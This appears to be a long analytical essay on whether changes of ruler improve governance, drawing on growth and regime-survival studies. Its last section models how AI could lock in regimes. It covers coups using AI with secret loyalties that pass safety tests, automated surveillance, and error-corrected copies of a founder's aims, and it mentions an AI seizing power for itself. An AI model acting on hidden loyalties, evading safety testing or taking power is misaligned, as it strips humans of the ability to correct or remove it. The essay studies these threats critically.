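The effect of changing rulers is hard to measure because rulers often fall when things are already going badly. If growth recovers after a coup, the new ruler may deserve the credit, or the slump that provoked the coup may simply have ended. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy, so the change of leader comes at a nearly random time.

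Jones and Olken gathered data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy might motivate an assassin, and had enough growth data for 57 of the rest. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.

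Growth varies a lot anyway, so they needed to know whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. Their test statistic was

J = (1/Z) × Σ [(POST − PRE)² / (2σ²/T)]

Here Z is the number of deaths, PRE and POST are the average growth rates before and after each death, T is 5 years, and σ² is the ordinary year-to-year variance of growth in that country. The denominator is the average squared change that chance alone would produce. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1.

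When a leader died, the squared change in average growth from the five years before to the five years after was, on average, 1.31 times what chance alone would produce. Yearly growth varies by about 6 percentage points, so chance alone gives a squared change of 2 × 36/5 = 14.4. If leaders typically differ from the average by 1.5 points of growth, replacing one adds 2 × 1.5² = 4.5, for a total of 18.9, which is 1.31 times 14.4. Jones and Olken therefore estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 points a year. This assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's. If successors tend to resemble the people they replace, leaders must differ by more than this.

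A J statistic of 1.31 or higher would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so this evidence is not overwhelming. A second test ranked the change in growth around each death against the changes at other dates in the same country. Its result was stronger, since one as extreme would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Jones and Olken also found that earlier growth did not predict when leaders died, and they found no unusual change in growth when they moved each death date five or six years earlier.

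The effect came from autocracies. Around the deaths of 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by 2.1 percentage points. Around the deaths of 22 democratic leaders, it was 1.00, the value expected by chance. A prime minister has to deal with a legislature, courts and a party that can replace him, so a new one has less room to change course. Constraints may also explain a difference among the autocrats. Growth changed sharply after the deaths of nine who ruled without political parties, but not detectably after the deaths of fifteen who had them. These groups are small, and autocracies with parties differ from those without in other ways.

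Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after autocrats died, which suggests that many of them had controlled monetary policy personally. They found no clear change in trade policy or armed conflict, and only mixed evidence of a change in government spending.

On average, growth barely changed after the 57 deaths, falling by 0.1 points. After the deaths of autocrats it rose by 0.4 points, but this was not reliably different from the result for democracies. A 2004 draft by Jones and Olken reported that autocrats' deaths appeared to improve growth, but the later version dropped that claim. Some countries improved dramatically. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards, and Mozambique's went from −7.7 percent under Samora Machel to 2.4 percent after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Since the average change was near zero, other countries must have done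 worse.

*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020) accepts that leaders matter in general, but it estimates each leader's own contribution to growth since 1950 and finds that few of these contributions are statistically distinguishable from zero. The arithmetic above helps explain this. Over a five-year period, chance moves a country's average growth by about 2.7 points, nearly twice the 1.5 points that separate a good leader from an average one. Insiders who want to replace a poor ruler have the same difficulty telling him from an unlucky one, unless he is as bad as Machel.

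### Why the regime usually survives

In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined what happened to the regimes of all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They summarised the results in *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016).

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
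| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

The contrast with other exits is partly a matter of definition, since a coup or revolt often removes the ruler and his regime together. A better comparison is with the normal risk of collapse. Half of the autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues recorded had ended within 14 years. If the risk were constant, about 5 percent would end each year and 78 percent would survive any five years, almost the same as the 76 percent that survived five years after a ruler's death. The death seems to add some danger at first, when 13 percent of regimes ended, and little after that. This comparison is rough, because regimes whose rulers die in office tend to be well established and their normal risk is probably below 5 percent a year.

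Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the calm after a ruler's natural death to the people who remain in power. A coup or an uprising is a sign that some of the elite, or much of the public, has turned against the government. A ruler who dies naturally is survived by an elite that had chosen to keep him. Its members want to keep their positions and could lose everything in a fight, so they look for a candidate most of them can accept. This is harder in personalist regimes, which have no strong party or army to organise the choice. About 22 percent of highly personalised regimes collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6 percent of the others.

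Some personalist regimes solve the problem of succession by becoming hereditary. The political scientist Jason Brownlee found in 2007 that elites were more likely to accept a ruler's son as his successor where the ruler predated the ruling party, so that the party had never had to choose a leader. The Duvaliers in Haiti and the Somozas in Nicaragua both passed power from father to son.

When a death did end a regime, another autocracy followed 70 percent of the time.

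### New rulers in old regimes

The results on growth and on survival are compatible, because a successor can change policy without changing who benefits from the regime, as in China, where Mao's party still governs. But growth changed most in regimes without parties, which are also the most likely to collapse, so some of the change may come from a new regime. In Guinea, which Jones and Olken give as an example of a sharp turnaround, soldiers seized power about a week after Sékou Touré died in 1984.

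Death limits how long an extreme ruler can last, but it doesn't by itself correct bad rule, because it does not remove bad rulers sooner than good ones. Most possible successors to a disastrous ruler would be better than he was, and most successors to an outstanding one would be worse. Jones and Olken estimate that in autocracies, replacing a ruler one standard deviation below average with an average one adds 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. After twenty years at that rate, the country would be about 50% richer than it would otherwise have been. Replacing a ruler one standard deviation above average with an average one reduces growth by the same amount. A bad ruler's death helps most where nobody can remove him by other means, but the benefit depends on his aims dying with him, which might not happen if an AI system carried them on.

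Stalin died on 5 March 1953 without naming an heir. A few months earlier he had denounced two of his most senior colleagues, Molotov and Mikoyan, in front of the Central Committee. Within weeks of his death, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, and they dropped a fabricated case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors. In July they accepted an armistice in Korea. They arrested the security chief, Lavrenty Beria, whom they feared, and had him shot. The terror had threatened the elite as much as anyone, so the new leaders had a strong reason to stop it.

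After Stalin died, his successors kept the Party's monopoly of power. In February 1955 the leadership pushed out Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's immediate successor as head of government, and Nikita Khrushchev became the dominant leader. He denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956 and sent tanks into Hungary the same year. His colleagues removed him in 1964 and let him retire on a pension, which would have been hard to imagine under Stalin. Leonid Brezhnev then reversed much of Khrushchev's liberalisation.

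Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression elsewhere also tends to fall in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially if he had ruled for twenty years or more. But repression tends to rise towards the end of a long reign, so part of the fall may be a return to earlier levels.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and his two elderly successors died within 28 months of one another, and in 1985 the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His reforms helped end the regime in 1991, 38 years after Stalin's death.

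Islam Karimov, who had ruled Uzbekistan since independence, died in 2016. According to Good Authority, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but power passed smoothly to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. In 2017 he let the official exchange rate fall by about half, to near the black-market rate, and over the next few years he freed a number of political prisoners and dismissed Karimov's security chief. In 2023 he held a referendum on a new constitution that lengthened the presidential term to seven years and allowed him to run again. The economy became more open and repression eased somewhat, but Uzbeks still could not vote their president out.

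Nicaragua may soon have its own succession. The Straits Times' *Ortega's frail return to public revives succession debate in Nicaragua* reports that President Daniel Ortega appeared confused at his first public event in more than two months, days before his 81st birthday in November 2026. His wife, Rosario Murillo, is 75 and has been co-president since 2025, and their son Laureano is 43. By Tullock's reasoning, Laureano is the safer heir because he can wait to take power, but Dora María Téllez, a former Sandinista commander who became a critic of Ortega, expects Murillo to keep all the power.

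## Whether the replacements rule better

Coups, revolts, wars and deaths all put new people in charge. Comparing each ruler with the one before is a natural way to test whether the newcomers govern better, but a small model shows that this comparison can miss correction even where it is working well.

### A country with two kinds of ruler

This example uses the invented country from the first section, but with different numbers. Every ruling house is still either good or bad. Good houses still last 100 years on average, but bad ones last only 25, and each new house has a 30 percent chance of being good, regardless of which house it replaces.

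Of ten new rulers, about three will be good and will rule for 300 years between them. The seven bad ones will rule for 175. The country therefore spends 300 of every 475 years under good rule. If p is the chance that a new ruler is good, and G and B are the average lengths of a good and a bad reign, then

share of time under good rule = pG / (pG + (1 − p)B) = 30 / 47.5 = 63%

The result changes a great deal with the risks that the two kinds of ruler face.

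| | Good rulers last | Bad rulers last | Time under good rule | Average unbroken run of bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 years | 25 years | 63% | 83 years |
| Both kinds ten times safer | 1,000 years | 250 years | 63% | 833 years |
| Both kinds equally at risk | 50 years | 50 years | 30% | 167 years |
| Bad rulers safer than good ones | 25 years | 100 years | 10% | 333 years |
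| First ruler permanent | For ever | For ever | All or none | 70% chance that it never ends |

Making every ruler ten times safer does not change the average, which depends only on the ratio of G to B. But a bad house now lasts 250 years on average, and since seven in ten successors are also bad, the average wait for a good one is 833 years. Someone born under a bad house has a 76 percent chance of still living under it at 70, compared with 6 percent in the starting case.

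Good rule is rarest when bad rulers are safer than good ones, which may happen where bad rulers pay off the few people who could remove them. If the first ruler never falls, the chance of permanent good rule is just the chance that this ruler is good, which is 30 percent. If a ruler instead became permanent at a random date much later, the chance that this ruler was good would be 63 percent.

In the starting case, 21 percent of changes replace a bad ruler with a good one, and another 21 percent do the reverse. The rest replace a ruler with one of the same kind. Successors are therefore no better on average than the rulers they replace, although the country has good rule most of the time. It benefits by keeping good rulers longer, which a historian comparing each ruler with the next would not see.

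Natural deaths are more informative, because they remove good and bad rulers alike. In the model's country, a death would make things worse on average, since the ruler on the throne has a 63 percent chance of being good and the successor only 30 percent. If autocrats differ as much as Jones and Olken estimated, annual growth should fall by about 1.5 percentage points after one dies. They found a small rise instead. This could be luck, but it may mean that modern autocracies remove bad rulers less efficiently than the model's country does.

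### What follows a fallen autocracy

Since the Second World War, more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down have given way to another autocracy. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy. Democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases where a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion forced the regime out, but in nearly three-quarters of cases where the regime lost an election or changed its own rules.

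Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a country where an opponent can win an election and take office is already close to democracy. Juntas also negotiate their exits more often than personalist dictators do. Geddes and colleagues did not control for such differences, and they describe the pattern as a starting point for research.

The odds of democracy following a fallen regime improved after the Cold War. From 1990 to 2010, the estimated chance was about two in three after a dominant-party regime fell and about one in two after a personalist one did.

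The record for monarchies is worse. Autocratic monarchy ended in eight countries after 1945, and only Nepal became a democracy. Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan had long civil wars. Libya got Qaddafi, and a series of coups in Iraq eventually brought Saddam Hussein to power. Geddes and colleagues say the fall of these monarchies arguably left most people worse off. That judgement covers only eight countries, and nobody knows how the kings would have governed if they had stayed. But it is hard to call the new regimes corrections, even though several of the kings were unpopular.

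A new autocracy can still govern better than the last one. The data set records who took over and how, but not how well they ruled.

### What democracy does to growth

Economic growth is a rough measure of how well new rulers perform, and many countries have recorded it since 1960. Reviews of the research up to the mid-2000s mostly concluded that democracy had no effect on growth or a negative one. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues challenged this in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back.

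"Democracy Does Cause Growth" estimates that a country which becomes a democracy and stays one is about 20 percent richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, which is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. On Jones and Olken's figures, an autocrat one standard deviation better than average would produce the same gain in nine years, but nobody has a reliable way to choose one.

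GDP typically dips just before a country becomes democratic. The dip is a further sign that economic failure helps to bring autocracies down. It also makes the benefits of democracy hard to measure, since a country coming out of a slump would probably have recovered under any government. Acemoglu and his co-authors tried three ways around this:

1. They compared countries whose GDP had followed similar paths in the preceding years.
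2. They estimated how likely each country was to democratise, given its recent GDP, and weighted the comparisons accordingly.
3. They used regional waves. Countries often become democratic soon after their neighbours do, so a wave in the region can push a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economy.

All three methods gave gains of about 20 to 25 percent. The new democracies also seemed to invest more, provide better schooling and health care, and have less unrest, though the evidence on these channels is weaker.

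Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, used the same data but let the effect of democracy vary by country. He compared 61 countries that had changed regime with 38 that never became democratic, including China and Vietnam. The average long-run gain was about 10 percent, at most half the earlier estimate.

Eberhardt also tested how much each result depended on a few observations by gradually removing countries with short records, or the most recent years. The estimates that Acemoglu and colleagues based on regional waves stopped being statistically significant after he removed only 3 to 7 percent of the data. His own estimates remained significant until he had removed at least a third.

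Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel Metrics*, corrected a statistical bias in the original method and found larger gains. They still estimated a single effect for all countries, so Eberhardt's objection still applies. All of these researchers find a positive average effect, and the smaller figure seems safer because it depends less on particular observations.

A country has to stay democratic to get the full benefit. In Eberhardt's sample, the median period of democracy was 12 years, counting those still under way in 2010. Many countries had gone back to autocracy, and some had democratised two or three times. The gain may also come more from voters' power to dismiss the next government than from the first elected one.

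### The cost of changing dynasties

In the two-type model, changing rulers does no harm. If every change takes a ten-year civil war, the country spends 52 percent of its time under good rulers, 30 percent under bad ones and 17 percent at war. If both kinds of ruler then become ten times less likely to be overthrown, the shares are 62, 36 and 2 percent. Where people can replace rulers only by fighting, longer reigns mean more time under both good and bad rulers and much less time at war.

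The change from the Ming to the Qing shows how long and deadly replacing a dynasty can be. The Manchus began attacking the Ming in 1618 and conquered the last holdout, on Taiwan, only in 1683. A widely repeated estimate is that 25 million people died. If China had about 150 million people, that was one in six.

Nobody counted the dead at the time, and some of the surviving figures are impossible. A Yangzhou resident who survived the Manchu massacre there in 1645 wrote that it killed more than 800,000 people, but modern historians doubt that the city was nearly that large. The official Qing history of the Ming attributes 600 million deaths in Sichuan to the rebel Zhang Xianzhong, several times the population of the whole empire. The tax registers are little help, since Ming officials registered about 3 million people in Sichuan in 1578, while the Qing listed only about 16,000 taxpaying units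 in 1661, when much of the province was in ruins and its surviving households were hard to find.

Even a correct death toll would not show how many deaths the change of dynasty caused. Drought, cold and epidemics killed many people in the last decades of the Ming and would have killed some of them under any government. A competent Ming court would have prevented some of the famine deaths, so those should be attributed to Ming misrule rather than to the dynasty's replacement.

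The Qing governed better than the late Ming in some ways. They cancelled the wartime surtaxes, and in 1712 the Kangxi emperor promised not to increase the number of people liable for the head tax. But they also seized farmland around Beijing for their soldiers and executed men who refused to wear their hair in the Manchu style. If each of the 25 million people who died in the war lost 30 years of life, the total loss was 750 million years, or five years for every person alive before the war. Lower taxes would have taken a long time to make up for that, and most of the people who eventually benefited were not those who had suffered.

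### Who gains when a state collapses

The costs look different if the old state was doing its subjects more harm than good. Luke Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that most states in history lived by taking from their people, and that ordinary people were often better off after a collapse. One of his examples is western Europe after Rome, where skeletons suggest that people grew taller.

Resilience, summarising earlier work by Kemp and his colleagues, estimates that inequality in the late western empire was three-quarters of its theoretical maximum, the point at which one person would own everything beyond what the others needed to survive.

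The argument works as long as the state takes more than it provides. Suppose a farmer grows 100 sacks of grain and hands over 40 in rent and taxes. If the state collapses and nobody else collects anything, he is better off as long as he harvests more than 60 sacks. If raiders take a fifth of his crop, he needs to grow 75 sacks to be as well off as before. Whether he gains therefore depends on how much his farm needed the old state's roads, markets and soldiers, and on who replaces it.

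The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins thinks that western Europeans lost a great deal. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), he pointed out that good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins had been common even on modest Roman farms but became rare or vanished in many places. Cattle became smaller too. These losses may be compatible with the evidence from skeletons. After wars and epidemics, fewer people shared the land and fewer lived in crowded, unhealthy towns, so the survivors could eat better while owning less. But the survivors' height doesn't account for the people who died.

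Somalia, whose central government collapsed in 1991, is a modern case. In a 2007 article, the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare before and after the collapse and found that 14 had improved, including life expectancy and infant mortality. But he compared the late 1980s with 2000 to 2005, which left out the famine and fighting of 1991–92, when hundreds of thousands of people died. The government that fell had also been unusually brutal, so the results of even a fair comparison might not apply to an average state.

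Kemp doesn't recommend collapse today, because most people no longer know how to grow their own food and modern states have nuclear weapons. Hand-picked examples also can't show how often collapse helped people in the past. Kemp's list of states can't show this yet either, because it doesn't record what followed each state's end.

### Olson's case for a secure ruler

Olson, who had blamed interest groups for the decline of stable countries, also gave a reason to want a stable ruler. In a 1993 article, he imagined a country full of roving bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next one. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps the others out, has a reason to take less. He will get a share of whatever his victims produce next year, so he gains by leaving them their tools and seed, and even by building things that make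 them more productive.

Suppose a ruler takes 40 percent of everything people produce. A bridge would cost him 60 and add 10 a year to output, so he would get 4 a year and need 15 years to recover his money. If he has a 10 percent chance of falling each year, he can expect to rule for another 10 years and won't build it, but if the chance is 2 percent, he can expect another 50 years and will. The two-type model is therefore too simple, because the same man may rule badly when he feels threatened and well when he feels safe.

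Olson thought that an heir would lengthen the ruler's horizon further. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, tested this on leaders who held power between 1874 and 2004. They counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, and they separated countries with strong legal and political limits on the leader from those without. Average growth per year was as follows:

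| | Weak limits on the leader | Strong limits on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary leader | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Other leader | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Besley and Reynal-Querol found that where limits on a leader's power were weak, economies grew faster under hereditary leaders than under others. The gap was about 1.8 percentage points a year after they allowed for income and for permanent differences between countries. Where limits were strong, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

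The hereditary leaders were not obviously more talented. In countries with weak limits, 45 percent of them had been to college, compared with 67 percent of the others. This fits Olson's idea that they had better reasons to govern well, but they may also have ruled in more settled times, since a ruler can hand power to his son only if he keeps it long enough. The other autocrats include men who had just seized power in a coup. Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against reading their result as proof of cause and effect.

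They also found that poor growth shortened the life of dynasties. In an average year, a country with a hereditary leader had a 4.7 percent chance of changing to a non-hereditary one. An extra point of growth over the previous five years lowered that chance by 2.6 points. Suppose that good families deliver one more point of growth than bad ones and face a yearly risk of 2.1 percent instead of 4.7. If three new families in ten are good, the country spends 49 percent of its time under good families, compared with 30 percent if growth made no difference. The finding is some of the best evidence that failing rulers lose power sooner, though it comes from a few hundred years of data in a small number of countries.

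### Popper's reply

Popper thought it was mad to base politics on the faint hope of finding excellent, or even competent, rulers, and he wanted institutions that could cope with the worst. The two-type model supports him. A country that learns to choose better, so that half of its new rulers are good, but removes good and bad rulers at the same rate has good rule half the time. A country that keeps choosing badly, with three good rulers in ten, but removes bad ones four times as fast as good ones has good rule 63 percent of the time.

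He accepted violence against a tyranny that made peaceful reform impossible, but only to create a state in which people could make later changes peacefully. Most of the forced falls that Geddes and colleagues recorded fail that test, since another autocracy usually followed. England's revolution of 1688 comes closer to meeting it. Leading politicians invited William of Orange to invade, and James II fled. Resilience counts the change as an upturn for the English state. Parliament then controlled the money that kings needed, so it could restrain a bad king without raising an army. Few people died in England, but thousands died in the war that followed in Ireland.

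Voters keep most of what a bridge adds to output, and they can punish a government that neglects it. Olson could argue that an elected government expecting to lose office in four years still has no more reason to build one than an insecure king. But he thought that people who earn their own living would vote for lower taxes than a king would set, and that property was safest in lasting democracies, where courts protect it whoever is in office.

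His case for a secure ruler also depends on the ruler not being too secure. In Besley and Reynal-Querol's model, a group of insiders decides whether the ruler's child may succeed him. Governing well takes effort, which the ruler makes only to improve his child's chances. Suppose he values the succession at 10 and avoiding that effort at 3. If an unsuccessful ruler's child would still have a 60 percent chance of being accepted, governing well raises the chance by 40 points, which is worth 4 to him, so he makes the effort. If the chance would be 90 percent anyway, governing well is worth only 1, so he doesn't make the effort, and if his family could never lose the throne, he would gain nothing by governing well.

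## How AI might stop regimes from falling

A ruler who can't lose power has little reason to govern well. No ruler has been in that position for long, and in *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether that was just luck. He was writing about totalitarian regimes, which control almost everything people do to try to remake how they behave, and the main ones were all short-lived.

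Caplan thought the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes could have lasted much longer. Only defeat in war removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concluded that the system softened because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. If he is right, old age ended the rule of Stalin and Mao, and misrule had very little to do with it.

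Caplan thought the successors lost faith mainly because, as senior officials, they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then learn and grow more slowly than its neighbours, until one of them could overthrow it at little risk. He most feared a totalitarian government of the whole world, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

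Artificial intelligence appears only in a footnote to Caplan's chapter, but later writers made it central to their arguments. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI able to do any mental work people can do could run institutions that preserve and pursue detailed aims for millions of years or longer. Stephen Clare wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that totalitarian regimes have always fallen to external competition, internal resistance or failed successions, and that a dictator might use AI to counter all three. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined in *AI-enabled coups* how a small group could use AI to take power.

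### Why one open route is enough

When several causes could each end a regime, their small yearly risks add up. Suppose a regime has a 2 percent chance each year of falling to a coup, 0.8 percent of falling to an uprising, 0.4 percent of falling to a foreign attack, and 0.8 percent of breaking up or reforming after a ruler dies, for a total yearly risk of 4 percent. Now suppose AI reduces these risks one after another, each by 99 percent.

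| Risks that AI has cut | Remaining hazard per year | Mean life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 25 years |
| Coups | 2.02% | 50 years |
| Coups and uprisings | 1.23% | 81 years |
| Coups, uprisings and foreign attack | 0.83% | 120 years |
| All of these and succession | 0.04% | 2,500 years |

Removing the last risk lengthens a regime's life far more than removing all the earlier ones combined, whichever risk comes last. A regime with an obedient army, a perfect secret police and no foreign enemies would still last only about 120 years if it had no way to deal with the death of its rulers. The lock-in argument therefore works only if all of its steps do.

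### Soldiers and officials who can't refuse

Ceaușescu fell when his army stopped using force, and Assad fell when many of his soldiers abandoned their positions. Even the harshest dictators have needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. They describe three ways in which a few people might use it to seize power:

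- A head of state or a military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The people who build AI systems give them a secret loyalty. The systems pass their safety tests, and an army deploys them without knowing whom they will obey.
- A few people inside a company or a government keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and break into other people's computers.

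The same systems could then keep the group in power. Anyone plotting a coup would have no troops to win over, and protesters would face machines instead of soldiers who might refuse to attack a crowd that included their relatives.

The argument that AI could free rulers from depending on people assumes that it can do almost all of their work, from writing reports to guarding prisons and repairing vehicles. If a third of the army is still human, the ruler still has to keep those soldiers loyal. The argument also assumes that people would let machines replace them, even though they could see what they were losing. Svolik's model offers a possible reason why they might. Replacing a battalion with machines also saves money, so a ruler's allies can't be sure that it is a power grab, and by the time they are sure, they may have no battalions left.

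However, AI soldiers might not be more obedient than human ones. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, test them for secret loyalties, and prevent a few people from having sole access to the best ones. AI soldiers built this way might refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened conscripts would.

If the step did work, it would also stop much of the decay described by Ibn Khaldun. A ruler with a machine army wouldn't need asabiyya, so it wouldn't matter if his followers' grandchildren grew up soft. Turchin's counter-elites would still exist but couldn't raise an army. If machines also produced most of the country's wealth, the ruler's income wouldn't collapse when overtaxed farmers stopped working. Ibn Khaldun thought that unjust rulers eventually fell because they couldn't pay their soldiers, so this would remove the main penalty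 for injustice in his theory.

### Finding the first rioter

Granovetter's crowd of 100 people riots only because one of them is willing to start alone. If the police had arrested that person beforehand, there would have been no riot. Surveillance makes such arrests possible if it reveals who is likely to act first. Earlier police states could collect far more recordings and letters than their staff could review, but software can go through all of them. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who expected AI to allow automated monitoring of everything that happens in public places, on the street and online.

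Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin's death, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the real threat was officials who hid their doubts until they had reached the top. He suggested that finding them would take something closer to mind-reading, such as brain scans or genetic tests for independent thinking. 80,000 Hours adds AI lie detection to these methods. Software that analyzed twenty years of an official's messages might be a cruder substitute.

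To keep out a leader like Gorbachev, the screening must be able to detect an intention that the official may not yet have. It is still unclear what Gorbachev meant to do when he took over in 1985. The people who run the screening must also want the regime to continue. Caplan thought the Politburo could have saved the Soviet system by considering only hard-liners. It didn't need new technology for that, but holding on to power wasn't its members' top priority.

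Opponents of a regime can use technology too. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain organise, and encrypted messages help dissidents do so today. Ord thought the balance between freedom and control might hold, or even shift towards freedom, but that there was a credible chance it would shift towards control.

Surveillance alone would hide a regime's decay without stopping it. The treasury could still run out of money, and interest groups could still multiply. A government that prevents every protest also can't learn from protests how badly it is ruling.

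### A lead over foreign rivals

Foreign states can invade a regime, help its opponents, or show its officials a better way to live. 80,000 Hours describes how a state with much more advanced AI than its rivals might conquer them, or threaten them until they gave up control of their most important systems. The state could then watch for anyone, at home or abroad, developing technology that might challenge it.

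Caplan's footnote responds to a similar idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2006) suggested that a country or bloc could use a breakthrough in something like AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought it "highly implausible" that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to rearrange world politics, because modern communications would spread it.

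Whether a short lead is enough depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI systems begin to do research ten times as fast as people. By the time its nearest rival reaches the same point, the leader has made five years' worth of ordinary progress. That might decide a conventional war, but it might not be enough against a rival with nuclear weapons unless the leader had also found a way to disable them. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't steal the system.

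A regime may not need to be ahead in AI to entrench itself at home. Clare points out that the government of one large country could buy, copy or steal the technology after others had invented it. He thinks taking control of a great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Caplan thought a world of several totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could also be stable. Their officials would see only similar misery abroad, and each state would have to keep up only with other stagnant ones. A new country could threaten this arrangement by breaking away and becoming freer and richer.

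A state that removed all its foreign rivals could still decay from within, and might do so faster. In Turchin's model of empires, cohesion depends on a hostile frontier, so a world state run by people would steadily lose cohesion. It would need obedient machines to replace the loyalty it lost by having no rivals.

### Aims that outlast their founder

Rulers have often tried to avoid the succession problem by prolonging their lives. Four of the 282 emperors in Wang's data died from an elixir. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-Sung of North Korea received blood transfusions from young people, and Nazarbayev spent millions from Kazakhstan's budget on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Caplan thought it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if doctors could have kept them in peak condition.

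AI could offer a way round the problem without extending human life. A founder could give an AI system control of the army, the police and the country's computer networks, and instruct it to keep pursuing his aims after his death. There would be no heir to plot against him and no Politburo to choose a reformer. According to *What is lock-in*, which compares several definitions of lock-in, Riedel regards values as locked in if an AI with stable values is the single highest authority in the world.

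The proposal depends on preserving the founder's aims exactly, and digital storage suits this much better than human memory. Each generation of officials understands its instructions a little differently, but a computer file consists of ones and zeros, so a program can detect and repair any change. Digital error correction could work like this:

1. The regime makes several identical copies of the AI system, including its aims, and keeps them in different places.
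2. A program regularly compares the copies bit by bit, a bit being a single one or zero.
3. Where the copies disagree, the program changes the minority to match the majority.
4. Before any machine wears out, the system transfers its copy to a new one.

A simple calculation shows how powerful this is. Suppose the system takes up 10 trillion bits, each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and the program compares the copies annually. An error survives only if more than half of the copies have the same bit wrong in the same year. For an odd number n of copies and a flipping chance p, the probability of this for any one bit is very nearly C(n, k) × p^k, where k = (n + 1)/2 is the smallest majority and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n.

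| Copies | Chance that a given bit goes wrong for good in a year | Lasting errors in the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 10 million a year |
| 3 | 3 in 1 trillion | 30 a year |
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10^23 | 1 in about 3 billion years |

Each extra pair of copies makes errors several hundred thousand times rarer, so storing aims for an extremely long time costs very little.

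The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the comparison program could corrupt all of them at once, and so could a person with access to every site. If the chance of such an event were 1 in 10,000 a year, it would happen once in 10,000 years on average, however many copies the regime kept. Protecting the copies from people and from shared mistakes is therefore harder than protecting them from ordinary wear.

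Putting an AI with a stored copy of the founder's aims in charge would stop decay from within more directly than any of the other steps. In Ibn Khaldun's account, dynasties declined because the founder's grandson had not lived through what the founder had. With the AI in charge, the founder's generation would in effect never leave office, and it would never correct his mistakes.

### What could still bring such a regime down

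Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in, but he counts lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Several serious objections to the idea need an answer.

**The AI might not stay loyal.** Error correction preserves whatever aims the system has. If its developers accidentally gave it slightly different aims from those the founder intended, and nobody noticed, every copy would preserve the mistake. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued in a comment that a person who uses AI to seize a country would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself, because he has to trust it and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. The commenter granted that if AI systems did seize a country and hand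 it over, that would be some evidence of their obedience. But they might obey him only while they still needed him.

The risk that AI would be disloyal is a much stronger objection to the founder's plan than to the possibility of lock-in. If the AI overthrew the regime, the regime's subjects would have another ruler they couldn't remove, perhaps one whose aims no human shares.

**Censorship could mislead the rulers.** Caplan noted that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news because a warning sounds like dissent. AI officials wouldn't fear prison, so they might report a failed harvest more honestly than a provincial governor would. That advantage could disappear if the regime trained them on censored records or penalised them for contradicting the founder. Even honest reports wouldn't help if the ruler didn't believe them, as when Stalin dismissed overwhelming evidence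 that Hitler was about to invade.

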